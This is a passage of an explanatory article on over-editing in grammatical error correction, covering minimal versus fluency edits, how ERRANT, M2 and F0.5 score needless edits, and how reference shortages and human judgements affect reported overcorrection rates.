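# Over-editing: unrequested change when language models correct and rewrite text

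## What counts as an unrequested change

Over-editing means changing more of a text than the request calls for. For example, a person asks a language model to fix the grammar of a letter, repair a translation, soften an email or update one paragraph of a long document. The model does so, but also swaps words, rewrites sentences or adds remarks that the person didn't ask for. Researchers have studied over-editing closely in grammatical error correction (GEC), the task of fixing errors in a text's grammar, spelling and punctuation.

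Suppose a learner of English writes *My brother have many friend at school.* The verb should be *has* and the noun should be *friends*. A model might return any of these:

- *My brother has many friend at school.*
- *My brother has many friends at school.*
- *My brother has made numerous friends at his school.*

The version that still reads *many friend* is under-edited because it leaves an error in place. The version with *has many friends* makes two minimal edits, each the smallest change that removes an error while keeping the writer's wording. The version with *numerous* also repairs both errors, but it inserts *made* and *his* and replaces *many* with a stiffer word. Each of these extras is an unrequested change, meaning a single addition, deletion or substitution that the request didn't ask for or make necessary. Together they amount to over-editing. They are also overcorrection, a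 narrower term, because the task was correction and the original wording was not wrong at those points. The added *his* also affects the meaning, since *at his school* suggests that the learner goes to a different one, which the original left open.

### Changes that other changes force

A model sometimes needs to change words the user never mentioned. If the user asks for *my brother* to become *my brothers* and the verb is *has*, the model must also change it to *have* to avoid introducing an error. Over-editing means making changes that the user didn't ask for and that the requested changes don't require.

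The SweLL project's *Correction annotation guidelines*, written for a corpus of learner Swedish, have a separate tag for follow-on changes, which are needed only because of another correction. When an annotator inserts a full stop, the next word needs a capital letter. When an annotator replaces a noun with one of a different gender, the possessive before it has to change from *min* to *mitt*. The learner got neither the capital nor the possessive wrong, so the tag keeps one mistake from counting as two. The SweLL project acknowledges that annotators cannot always tell which of two linked corrections made the other necessary.

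Whether a change is necessary also depends on what the writer meant. *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022), gives the example *I like the ice cream*, which contains an error if the writer likes ice cream in general but not if the writer is comparing one dessert with another. Dialect matters too, since changing *dreamed* to *dreamt* may suit a British text but would be a mistake in an American one. Many GEC systems process one sentence at a time and lack the context to settle such cases. Reasonable people would classify some changes differently, but replacing *many* with *numerous* in *many friends* is clearly unnecessary, because no plausible intention or dialect makes the original wrong.

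### Minimal edits and fluency edits

In most GEC corpora, the annotators made minimal corrections. In 2016, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues argued in *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* that this was the wrong goal. In one of their examples, *From this scope, social media has shorten our distance*, correcting only the verb gives *has shortened our distance*, which is grammatical but sounds unnatural to a native speaker. They preferred *From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us.* Such changes, called fluency edits, go beyond removing errors to make acceptable or awkward text sound more natural.

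Experts and crowd workers edited the same sentences under two instructions. One read "Make the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical." The other allowed any changes that would make the sentence read as if a native speaker had written it. Under the freer instruction, the experts made about four edits per sentence and the crowd workers about seven. People also over-edit when instructions are loose. One crowd worker took a garbled sentence that began *Genetic disorder may or may not be* and returned one that began *Genetic factors can manifest overtly as disease*.

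Minimal edits are hard to distinguish from fluency edits. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) distinguished them largely by length in *JFLEG*, a corpus of fluency corrections. They define a minimal edit as a minor change to one or two words that addresses an immediate error, and a fluency edit as one that reorders or rewrites a clause or otherwise alters more than two words in a row. Changing *many* to *numerous* fits neither definition, because it alters only one word and corrects no error. Bryant and colleagues add that the two kinds cannot be fully separated, because every fluent correction contains the minimal ones. More recently, in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tried a prompt that lists 25 categories of error and classes every other edit as off-task. It helped some models and hindered others.

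Fluency edits can also add content. The Computational SLA working group's *Shared task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, a competition for GEC systems, illustrates minimal and fluency edits with a learner's text: *My mother became very sad, no food. But my sister better five months later.* The minimal version says that the mother *ate no food* and the sister *felt better*. The fluent version has the mother *very distressed*, says she *refused to eat*, and opens the next sentence with *Luckily*. The learner's text doesn't mention a refusal or express relief. The minimal version also adds the verb *ate*, but the original sentence is hardly grammatical without a verb.

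Whether a fluency edit counts as over-editing depends on the request. A request for natural-sounding English covers fluency edits, but it doesn't permit unlimited rewriting. The annotators for *JFLEG*, for example, had instructions to make each sentence sound native but also to be conservative and keep the original words and structure as far as possible.

A user who types "correct this" may often welcome some polish, but many requests in GEC research are more specific. *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (Davis, Caines and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt from earlier work that asks the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to return an unchanged copy if there are none. A synonym swap goes beyond that request, even if the user likes the synonym. Karpo and Chernodub describe models swapping synonyms, polishing text and rephrasing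 clauses in reply to such requests.

### Why people want restraint

The oldest reason for correcting only errors comes from teaching. According to Davis and colleagues, a correction should help learners say what they were trying to say, and show them how to amend an error instead of how to avoid it. Suppose a learner writes *My brother has many friend at school*. If this is corrected to *My brother has many friends at school*, the learner can see that *friend* lacked an *s*. If it becomes *My brother has made numerous friends at his school*, the text also has three changes that correct nothing, and the learner may well conclude that *many* was a mistake.

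Unrequested changes matter more when the corrected text is the only feedback a learner gets. According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a paper on whether language models can replace language teachers, models tend to respond with an immediate reformulation, often without inviting the learner to attempt the repair and without explaining the rule. The learner then has only the difference between the two texts to learn from. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of English writing by Japanese pupils, notes that teachers correcting by hand also often mix grammatical fixes with changes of style.

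However, Davis and colleagues report that in two early evaluations, human raters preferred the corrections of OpenAI's GPT models to those of other systems because they read more fluently. The samples were small, about 100 sentences from each test set. The raters were also comparing finished sentences, so their preferences do not show which corrections help learners find their mistakes.

Reviewers have a more practical reason to want restraint, because they have to check every change in an edited contract or article, needed or not. Needless changes can take longer to check than needed ones. A reviewer can confirm *friends* at a glance but has to ask the writer about *at his school*. The author remains responsible for the text. If the account of the mother's illness goes to a doctor or a court, the person who signed it will have to answer for *refused to eat*, even if a model added it and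 the author missed it.

### How a language model rewrites a text

A language model that returns a full corrected text generates all of it anew, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, whereas a person correcting on paper leaves most of the page alone. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the original, the instruction and what it has generated so far. Even the words that look untouched in the output have been generated again. The word *many* stays in the text only if it is chosen again over alternatives such as *numerous* and *several*, and much the same applies to every other word.

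Even a small chance of changing each word adds up over a paragraph. If each word in a 100-word paragraph independently had a 99% chance of staying the same, the whole paragraph would stay the same about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). This figure is only an illustration. In practice the chances are not independent, because once the model has produced *made* after *has*, the next words have to fit *has made*. Some specialised GEC systems avoid the problem. They tag the faulty words and apply a change to those, as Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) explain in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*.

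Training sets the probabilities, usually in three stages. The first produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which favours wording that was likely in its training text. The second, instruction tuning, trains the model further on requests paired with good responses, which teaches it to answer "fix the grammar" with a corrected letter instead of the letter's next paragraph. The third, preference training, moves the model towards responses that human or model judges rate higher. Staruch and colleagues attribute the pull towards fluent output to the first two stages, through the goal of predicting the next token and the flexibility that instruction tuning adds. Preference training could plausibly add to this pull if judges reward smoother sentences regardless of whether the original needed smoothing.

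### Counting the changes

Over-editing is hard to measure in most tasks that language models do. If someone asks for a birthday poem, there is no original text to compare it with. In a correction task, most of the input should stay unchanged, so a program can compare the two texts and find every change. In NUCLE, a corpus of essays by university students in Singapore, annotators changed only 38% of the sentences, according to figures that Napoles and colleagues compiled. The average sentence there is 115 characters long, and the average difference between original and correction is 6 characters.

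Automatic post-editing (APE), in which a system corrects a machine translation using the source text, allows the same comparison, as does the repair of computer programs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compares each repair with the smallest change known to undo the bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High solved 82% of the tasks on the first attempt but made more than four times as much excess change as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a difference that running the programs would not have revealed.

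The usual measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Counted in words, *My brother has many friends at school* is 2 away from the learner's sentence, with *have* and *friend* each replaced. *My brother has made numerous friends at his school* is 5 away, with three replacements and two insertions. Counted in characters, the first correction is 3 away, two for changing *have* to *has* and one for adding *s* to *friend*. Corrections in *JFLEG* average 13 characters per sentence, compared with 3 to 6 in four other corpora. Sakaguchi and colleagues counted a moved phrase as one edit, whereas ordinary edit distance counts the deletion and reinsertion of each word.

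Distance alone cannot tell a good edit from a bad one. *My brother has numerous friend at school* is also 2 away from the original, yet it fixes one error, misses the other and replaces a word that was fine. Telling these cases apart takes a reference, a human-made correction against which to score the output, and two further measures. Precision is the share of a system's edits that are right. Recall is the share of needed edits that it made. With *My brother has many friends at school* as the reference, and each changed word counted separately, the scores are:

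| Output | Edit distance in words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My brother has many friend at school.* | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| *My brother has many friends at school.* | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| *My brother has made numerous friends at his school.* | 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| *My brother has numerous friend at school.* | 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Overcorrection lowers precision and under-editing lowers recall, and one system can have both problems. In an early study, *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT had higher recall than the best specialised systems of the time but much lower precision. On longer sentences it also left more errors uncorrected. A system's overall score depends on how the two measures are weighted. The standard benchmarks of learner English use a score called F0.5, which gives precision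 more weight, on the view that a wrong suggestion harms a learner more than a missed error.

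## Scoring corrections so that needless edits cost more

To compute an F0.5 score, a scoring program compares a learner's sentence with a system's correction and a human annotator's reference correction. It identifies the edits that the system and the annotator each made, counts how many match, and turns the counts into one number. Each of these steps affects how much a needless edit lowers the score.

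### From texts to counts

The usual program for English is ERRANT, the ERRor ANnotation Toolkit, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*. Suppose a system receives the learner's sentence *My brother have many friend at school* and returns *My brother has numerous friends at his school*. ERRANT first aligns the words of the two sentences so that the total penalty for insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps is as low as possible. Unlike plain edit distance, which penalizes every substitution equally, ERRANT gives a smaller penalty when two words share a part of speech or a dictionary form, so it pairs *friend* with *friends*. It leaves *his*, which the system added, unpaired.

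The program then extracts the edits, recording where each one begins and ends in the original and what replaces that text. ERRANT merges neighbouring differences that belong together, so a change from *eat* to *has eaten* counts as one edit. In the example it finds four edits.

Next, about 50 rules assign each edit one of 25 types, such as spelling, verb tense or punctuation, and record whether the edit adds, removes or replaces words. For example, changing *iss* to *is* counts as spelling, *are* to *is* as agreement, and *was* to *is* as tense. Five researchers each rated the labels on 200 edits, and each found at least 95% good or acceptable. The labels describe the type of change, not whether the text needed it. ERRANT labels a change from *big* to *wide* as an adjective error even if *big* was fine. Researchers can use the labels to break a score down by type, but the labels don't affect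 the overall score.

Finally, ERRANT compares the system's edits with the reference's. Two edits match only if they cover the same words and put the same wording in their place. If the reference is *My brother has many friends at school*, the result is:

| Place in the original | System's edit | Reference's edit | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *have* | *has* | *has* | True positive |
| *many* | *numerous* | none | False positive |
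| *friend* | *friends* | *friends* | True positive |
| before *school* | insert *his* | none | False positive |

A true positive (TP) is a system edit that matches the reference, and a false positive (FP) is one that doesn't. A false negative (FN) is a reference edit that the system missed, and there are none here. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which is 2 of 4. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), which is 2 of 2. In practice, the program adds up the counts over a whole test set before calculating any scores. If several annotators corrected a sentence, it uses the reference most favourable to the system.

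### The right place with the wrong wording

A system can find a real error and still get no credit. Bryant, Felice and colleagues give the example *I often look at TV* in *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, where the reference replaces *look at* with *watch*. If a system replaces *look at* with *see* instead, ERRANT finds no match and counts both a false positive for *see* and a false negative for the missing *watch*. The system would have scored better by leaving the error alone, because ERRANT would then have counted only the false negative.

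Low precision can reflect failed repairs as well as overcorrection. In a failed repair, the wording did need changing but the system chose the wrong replacement. ERRANT can also score detection alone, ignoring the new wording. Most teams in the BEA-2019 competition scored roughly 12 to 17 points higher on F0.5 when they only had to identify the faulty words, which suggests that a good part of their false positives were attempts to repair real errors. A false positive can also be a good correction that no annotator made, so low precision is a reason to suspect over-editing but doesn't measure it.

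### M2 and ERRANT

Dahlmeier and Ng (2012) introduced the older M2 scorer, short for MaxMatch, in *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* to fix an unfairness in an earlier competition. One system had correctly changed *feeds word into* to *feeds a word into*. The annotator had recorded this correction as replacing *word* with *a word*, but the competition's program recorded the system's edit as inserting *a*. The program found no such insertion in the reference, so it marked the edit wrong.

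M2 avoids this by considering every shortest way to describe the system's changes, as well as descriptions that bundle neighbouring changes into a single edit with at most two unchanged words. It lays these out as paths through a graph, gives a large negative weight to any edit that matches the reference, and takes the path with the lowest total weight, which always has the most matches. When Dahlmeier and Ng rescored five teams from the competition, all five F1 scores rose, and the best went from 21.1 to 23.0.

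The two scorers differ mainly in when they use the reference. M2 uses it to determine where the system's edits begin and end, whereas ERRANT sets those boundaries before comparing the edits with the reference. Bryant and colleagues found that M2's flexibility inflates scores, because it can merge two nearby false positives into one. If a system wrongly changes *is a cat* to *are a cats*, it has made two bad edits, but M2 can count the whole phrase as one. So M2 tends to undercount needless edits that occur close together, as they often do when a model rephrases a clause.

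ERRANT can be too harsh, because human annotators don't always draw the boundaries of an edit where its rules do. Some BEA-2019 teams submitted the official corrected sentences for the practice data and scored only about 86 out of 100. The winning team's output scored 69.5 when ERRANT used the annotators' own boundaries, 74.2 when ERRANT redrew the boundaries in the references too, and 76.5 with M2.

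### Why a needless edit weighs four times as much

F0.5 belongs to a family of scores called F-beta, which combine precision (P) and recall (R):

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets the balance. At β = 1 the two count equally, which gives the score called F1. Below 1, precision counts for more. With β = 0.5, the formula is the same as a weighted average of reciprocals:

1 / F0.5 = 0.8 × (1 / P) + 0.2 × (1 / R)

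Since 1 / P is (TP + FP) / TP and 1 / R is (TP + FN) / TP, this becomes (TP + 0.8 FP + 0.2 FN) / TP. Turning the fraction over and multiplying top and bottom by 1.25 gives the score in terms of counts:

F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 FN + FP)

In the F0.5 formula, a missed error adds 0.25 to the denominator and a needless edit adds 1, four times as much. Researchers usually describe F0.5 as weighting precision twice as heavily as recall. That describes β, which the formula squares to give the factor of four. An edit in the right place with the wrong wording adds 1.25, five times as much as leaving the error alone.

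In the example about the brother, the version with *numerous* and *his* scores 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56, even though it fixes both errors. A version that fixes only the verb and leaves *many friend* scores 1.25 / 1.5, or 0.83.

The weighting can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a text has 10 errors. System A fixes 6 of them and makes 1 needless edit, while System B fixes 9 and makes 6 needless edits.

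| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 6 | 9 |
| False positives | 1 | 6 |
| False negatives | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| F0.5 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

B scores slightly higher than A on F1 but much lower on F0.5. To beat A on F0.5 while still fixing 9 errors, B could make at most 2 needless edits, which would give it a score of 0.83. With 3, its score would fall to 0.78.

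The same arithmetic shows when a system should risk an uncertain edit. Adding an edit raises F0.5, on average, only if its chance of being right is more than 0.8 times the current score, which for system A means at least 63%. Under F1 the threshold is half the current score, or 35% for A. A system tuned for F0.5 will therefore withhold many edits that would be worth trying under F1.

In the BEA-2019 results, a team called ML@IITB made 3,678 correct edits and 1,920 false positives, while another, LAIX, made 2,618 correct edits and 960 false positives. ML@IITB made 1,060 more correct edits, but also 960 more wrong ones. LAIX came third in the main track with an F0.5 of 66.8, and ML@IITB came seventh with 64.7. On F1, ML@IITB would have come second. It also came second on GLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words the output shares with the reference, while LAIX fell to ninth. Bryant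 and colleagues found that GLEU followed recall closely.

### How F0.5 became the standard

The score came into wide use through shared tasks, competitions in which teams run their systems on the same unseen texts. The 2013 task at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, covered five types of error and used F1. The 2014 task covered all types and switched to F0.5. The organisers, Ng, Wu and colleagues, explained in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2014) that people will accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate.

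Their test set is still in use. It contains 50 essays (1,312 sentences) by 25 students at the National University of Singapore who were not native English speakers. Each student wrote one essay on whether carriers of a genetic risk must tell their relatives and another on social media. Two native English speakers corrected the essays independently. Thirteen teams took part, and the best F0.5 was 37.3.

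The new score changed the ranking. The team from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had the second-highest recall, 29.4%, but a precision of only 21.6%. It came ninth on F0.5 and would have come fifth on F1.

Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian (2015), in *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, objected that the organisers had justified the change by intuition alone. They tested the change by asking eight native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics to rank the outputs of twelve of the systems, along with the unedited text, and checking how well the judges' ranking agreed with F-beta at different values of β. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation was 0.65 for F1 and 0.69 for F0.5. It peaked at 0.76 with β = 0.18 and dropped to 0.67 at 0.1. The researchers recommended a β between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.2, a needless edit would weigh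 25 times as much as a missed error.

The judges also ranked the unedited text above two systems. One of these, from National Tsing Hua University, had come fifth in the official ranking. F0.5 gives unedited text zero because it has no true positives. A system that corrected only three kinds of error, and caught under 2% of all errors, came sixth with the judges but tenth on F0.5 among the same systems.

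These results support moving from F1 towards precision, but they don't settle the exact weight. The correlations are based on thirteen outputs, and individual judges agreed only weakly. The systems were also poor by current standards. Apart from the very cautious one, none had a precision above 42%, so the judges often saw edits that damaged the text. Language models more often make needless edits that read well, and human raters preferred such fluent output in the small evaluations that Davis and colleagues describe.

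The next comparable competition came five years later, in 2019, when BEA, a workshop on educational applications, held one with a larger and more varied test set. The set has 350 essays (4,477 sentences) on about 50 topics, written by 334 people who range from beginners to native speakers. Each sentence has five sets of corrections. The organisers kept these corrections private, so researchers have to upload their output to a website to get a score.

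The BEA-2019 organisers kept F0.5 as the main score but replaced the M2 scorer with ERRANT, arguing that ERRANT could report results for each type of error. They also compared both scorers with human judgements of the CoNLL-2014 systems and found that neither agreed with people consistently better than the other. The comparison supported the change of scorer but did not test how much weight precision should have.

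F0.5 has since become the default in the ERRANT software as well, according to the PyPI page for *ERRANT v3.0.2*. In 2026, Karpo and Chernodub still used it as their main score on both test sets, calculating it with M2 for CoNLL-2014 and ERRANT for BEA-2019. The weight that the organisers chose for grammar checkers in 2014 is now used to rank language models on grammar correction.

### What the score leaves out

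F0.5 gives every false positive the same weight, regardless of how much harm it does. In the sentence *In 2019 the trial did show a benefit*, for example, inserting a comma after *2019* is harmless, but inserting *not* after *did* reverses the finding. Both insertions are needless, and each adds 1 to the denominator.

ERRANT's labels can separate punctuation from other edits, which helps a little. Punctuation accounts for about 17% of the corrections in the BEA-2019 test set, so it has a large influence on the overall score. But the labels don't measure harm. Replacing *big* with *large* and replacing *big* with *small* are both adjective edits. Longer changes don't reliably count for more either, because one edit can cover several words. In one of ERRANT's examples, changing *at his best* to *well* is a single edit, so rewriting a phrase can be penalized no more than changing a comma.

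The score also depends on how frequent errors are in the original text. Suppose system A from the example above works on a text ten times as long that still has only ten errors. It again fixes 6, and it makes needless edits at the same rate per page, so it now makes 10. Its F0.5 drops from 0.79 to 0.41, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The formula has no term for words that a system correctly left alone. F0.5 therefore doesn't measure the rate of over-editing, and scores on error-filled learner essays are a poor guide to how much a model would alter a nearly clean report.

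A system can also score well by making few edits. Ng and colleagues give the example of a system that fixes one of a sentence's three errors and changes nothing else. Its F0.5 is 0.71, while its F1 is 0.50. A system that fixes half the errors and makes no needless edits has an F0.5 of 0.83, while one that fixes every error but also makes one needless edit per error gets 0.56. A learner who wants to find all their mistakes might well prefer the second system.

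*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) shows this trade-off on a larger scale. The researchers had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in enough of the versions. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on CWEB-G, a set of web texts with few errors. Compared with the model's ordinary output, keeping only the edits that appeared in all eight versions raised F0.5 from 22.9 to 36.9 but lowered recall from 61.5% to 33.1%.

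The vote raised precision from 19.8% to 37.9%. For every 100 corrections in the reference, the ordinary output contained about 311 edits, of which about 249 didn't match the reference. After the vote there were about 87 edits, of which 54 didn't match. A reviewer would have roughly 195 fewer unmatched edits to check, but 28 more errors would remain in the text. Many editors would accept that exchange, and F1 also improves, from about 30 to 35. But readers can't tell from the increase in F0.5 alone that the system fixes only about half as many errors as before.

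However, a system that makes too few edits also scores poorly. The cautious system that the human judges liked in 2015 was right in 70% of its edits, by far the highest precision in the CoNLL-2014 task, but it made so few edits that its F0.5 was only 7.8.

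## When a good edit is scored as an error

A reference contains one way to correct a sentence, but there are usually many. The CoNLL-2014 essays include the sentence *This is especially to people who are overseas.* One annotator changed it to *especially true for people* and the other to *especially relevant to people*. A system that wrote *especially important for people* would also have repaired the error, but its edit would match neither reference and would count as a false positive. The main objection to reported overcorrection rates is that they include some good corrections that no annotator wrote.

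### How many ways there are to correct a sentence

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated how many valid corrections a sentence has. They asked crowd workers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the same essays, and to change only what was necessary. From the variety in the answers, they estimated that an unlimited supply of workers would produce an average of 1,351 different corrections per sentence.

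That figure counts whole sentences, so it grows quickly. Two independent errors with ten possible repairs each allow 100 versions. Most versions are rare. On average, only about nine per sentence had at least a 1% chance of coming from any given worker, and those nine accounted for 58% of the probability. But when three annotators checked the workers' answers, they judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time.

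Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect corrector, which always returned a correction that a worker might have written and was therefore assumed to make no mistakes. With two references per sentence, its F0.5 was only 0.42. Two real systems scored higher, although the systems of that time changed much less of the text than human correctors did. Even with 20 references, only about half of the perfect corrector's sentences exactly matched a reference.

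A system tuned to such a score learns to leave difficult errors alone. Suppose it is 90% sure that a phrase is wrong and has an 80% chance of finding a valid repair, but the references cover only 10% of the valid repairs. A repair then has an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) of matching a reference, while leaving the phrase alone has a 10% chance of being right. The system is therefore more likely to score well by leaving the phrase alone, even though the phrase is probably wrong. Specialised GEC systems may look precise partly because they avoid errors with many possible repairs, which makes language models look worse by comparison.

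### What happens with more references

Fang and colleagues rescored their 2023 ChatGPT results on CoNLL-2014 against corrections by ten annotators. They estimated human performance by scoring each annotator against the other nine.

| Corrector | F0.5, standard references | F0.5, ten annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| GECToR (specialised) | 66.3 | 80.5 |
| T5 large (specialised) | 66.8 | 81.2 |
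| Human annotators | – | 72.6 |

ChatGPT came within a point of the human annotators, but the specialised systems improved too. ChatGPT still trailed T5 by 9.5 points, down from 13.6, so the shortage of references explains about 30% of the original gap.

The F0.5 formula also gives a rough idea of how much apparent overcorrection the extra references removed. If recall did not fall when they were added, ChatGPT's precision must have risen from 51% to between 67% and 75%. The share of its edits that matched no reference would then have dropped by a third to a half, from 49% to between 25% and 33%. The same calculation for T5 gives a drop from 28% to between 5% and 22%. Even on the assumptions that favour ChatGPT most, a larger share of its edits than of T5's matched no reference. Some of those unmatched edits will have been failed repairs, and others good corrections that all ten annotators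 missed.

The same fraction may not apply to current models. Karpo and Chernodub tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro against the standard references and did no human evaluation, so an unknown share of the overcorrections they count may be good edits.

### What happens when people judge the edits

In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) had three native speakers judge corrections directly. The judges saw CoNLL-2014 sentences corrected by eleven specialised systems, GPT-3.5, and human experts making either minimal or fluency edits. They marked the errors in each original sentence, decided whether they would apply each edit to improve the text, and checked whether the edit fixed an error they had marked. The researchers used these judgements to calculate an F0.5 score for each sentence and ranked the correctors by those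 scores.

The judges rated the experts' fluency edits highest, at 0.68, and GPT-3.5 second, at 0.58. The experts' minimal edits got 0.08 and the unedited text −0.80. But the M2 scorer gave low scores to both GPT-3.5 and the fluency edits. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the judges' ratings when those two were excluded. Including them lowered the correlation to −0.24, and adding eleven minimal and three fluent references per sentence raised it only to −0.15.

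This is strong evidence that reference-based scores undervalue fluent correctors. It is weaker evidence about overcorrection, because a judge may want to apply an edit that improves an already correct phrase. The judges also often disagreed about the edits, with an agreement score of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide valid edits that match no reference into those that repair a real error in a way the references lack and those that improve text that was already correct. They call only the improvements to correct text overcorrections. If a writer asked for errors to be fixed, a different repair does what they asked, so it is unfair to score it as an error.

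Experts in teaching, proofreading or linguistics judged many of the edits in the *JELV* dataset. An edit was valid if it was grammatical, kept the meaning and made the sentence more fluent. The dataset labels 1,459 of its 2,797 edits (52%) as valid. The researchers assembled a balanced set and accepted 835 edits as valid without a new check because they came from existing references, so the 52% does not estimate the share of false positives that are valid.

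The researchers used the data to test an automatic judge of edits, which was about 79% accurate. They also asked four language models for alternative corrections to sentences from BEA-2019. For the training sentences, the judge cut the average number of corrections from 11.5 to 3.9. It rejected about two thirds of them even though its standard allows changes that make the wording more fluent, and the researchers had told the models what makes an edit valid. The instructions for labeling the judge's training data treat synonym swaps as invalid unless they measurably improve clarity or fluency, so replacing *many* with *numerous* would probably fail.

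Zhan and colleagues also give overcorrections their own weight, α, in the precision formula:

Precision = TP / (TP + other FP + α × overcorrections)

They looked for the α that brought the scores closest to the human judgements of Kobayashi and colleagues. For ranking whole systems on the full data, the best values were between 0.06 and 0.19, so an overcorrection would count less than a fifth as much as another false positive. But on the genetics essays alone, the best value ranged from 0 to 1.81, depending on the comparison. The judges may have been fairly tolerant of overcorrection, but the values vary too much to tell how tolerant.

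### The case for fluency

If people prefer fluent corrections, perhaps the references are written to the wrong standard. Sakaguchi and colleagues had argued this in 2016, and their recommendations led to *JFLEG*. To build it, Napoles and colleagues took 1,511 sentences that learners had written for the TOEFL English exam and collected four corrections of each from a pool of 50 screened crowd workers.

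The corrections show how much fluent rewriting varies. Two workers' versions of the same sentence differed by 15 characters on average, while a correction differed from the original by 13. Still, at least two workers gave identical corrections for 36% of the sentences. Although the corpus was built for fluency, most corrections did not involve rewriting a clause. In a sample of 100 corrections, 69% contained a minimal edit and only 25% contained a fluency edit.

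The choice of references can reverse how a system is judged. Of four systems, AMU had the highest M2 score on CoNLL-2014 but scored lowest on JFLEG. ChatGPT's precision on BEA-2019 was about 34%, which looks like severe overcorrection, but Fang and colleagues found that its best GLEU score on JFLEG was 63.5, higher than the human score of 62.4.

But fluency can conceal damage. The system that human judges ranked highest on *JFLEG* in 2017 also changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences that Napoles and colleagues examined. One learner had written *First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly.* The system returned *First, please let me buy something bad.*

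Newer measures are designed to reward good rewrites but not ones like this. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score corrections for grammar, faithfulness to the original meaning and fluency, without a reference. They tested it on the judgements that Kobayashi and colleagues had collected. When one correction came from a rewriting system and the other from a traditional one, ERRANT matched the human preference only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the new measure matched it 73% of the time.

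### Why a better sentence can still be over-edited

Suppose a learner writes *I have many friends* and asks for a grammar check, and the model returns *I have a wide circle of friends*. The new sentence is grammatical, fluent and nearly the same in meaning, and a panel of judges might prefer it. But the original had no error, and the learner did not ask for better phrasing. Human preferences can show that an edit is good, but we need the original text and the instruction to tell whether it was requested.

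Measures without references usually miss over-editing. In *There's No Comparison*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2016) proposed scoring grammaticality alone, because scoring against references penalises correct edits that the references don't contain. A grammaticality score would be equally high for both sentences about friends. The criteria that Ryu and colleagues use would, if anything, favour the rewrite. Goto and colleagues acknowledge that reference-free measures agree better with human judgements but make it difficult to tell how much a system overcorrects.

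*Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023) recommends studying human post-edits, the changes people make to a system's output. This method would give credit for unusual but valid corrections. But it would probably miss over-edits such as *a wide circle of friends*, because an editor who is improving the output has no reason to restore the original *many*.

Fang and colleagues had three postgraduate students rate the fluency and overcorrection of edits to 150 CoNLL-2014 sentences by ChatGPT and three other systems. At every sentence length, the students rated ChatGPT the most fluent and the most prone to overcorrection. They counted correct changes that went beyond the reference as overcorrection, so their ratings don't mean that the extra edits made the text worse.

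### Measuring what should have stayed the same

The problem of missing references is much smaller for text that has no errors. Returning the text unchanged is a fully correct response, so researchers don't need to list alternatives. They can measure the share of error-free sentences that a system alters, known as its false-alarm rate. Whoever checks the sentences beforehand may still overlook a mistake, but they only have to decide whether each one contains an error.

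A system with a low false-alarm rate can still make many needless changes. If it alters 5% of correct sentences, it will make about 10 needless changes in a document with 200 correct sentences, assuming one change per altered sentence. If the document also has five real errors and the system fixes them all, a reviewer will have about 15 changes to check, two thirds of them needless.

*CLFEC* (2026), a study of correcting language and factual errors in Chinese professional writing, counts edits per 100 characters. On error-free text, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters with a retrieval-based method and 0.39 when it worked as an agent. The reference corrections for the dataset's mixed set of faulty texts made 0.72.

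Edit distance from the input can be measured without a reference, but how to interpret it depends on the task. In *XATU*, Zhang, Gurajada and colleagues (2023) compared inputs with their reference edits in nine datasets. The average distance was 1.5 tokens for *JFLEG* sentences and 13.6 for a dataset of updates to Wikipedia articles. Ten changed tokens would be a warning sign in a grammar check but normal in an update. Other approaches compare the output with a known minimal repair, or have the model make a change and then undo it.

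### The keep part of SARI

SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016 to evaluate text simplification, checks separately what a system added, kept and deleted. Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2022), in *EDITEVAL*, describe it as the average of three F1 scores:

SARI = (F1 for adding + F1 for keeping + F1 for deleting) / 3

The keep part uses only material from the original text:

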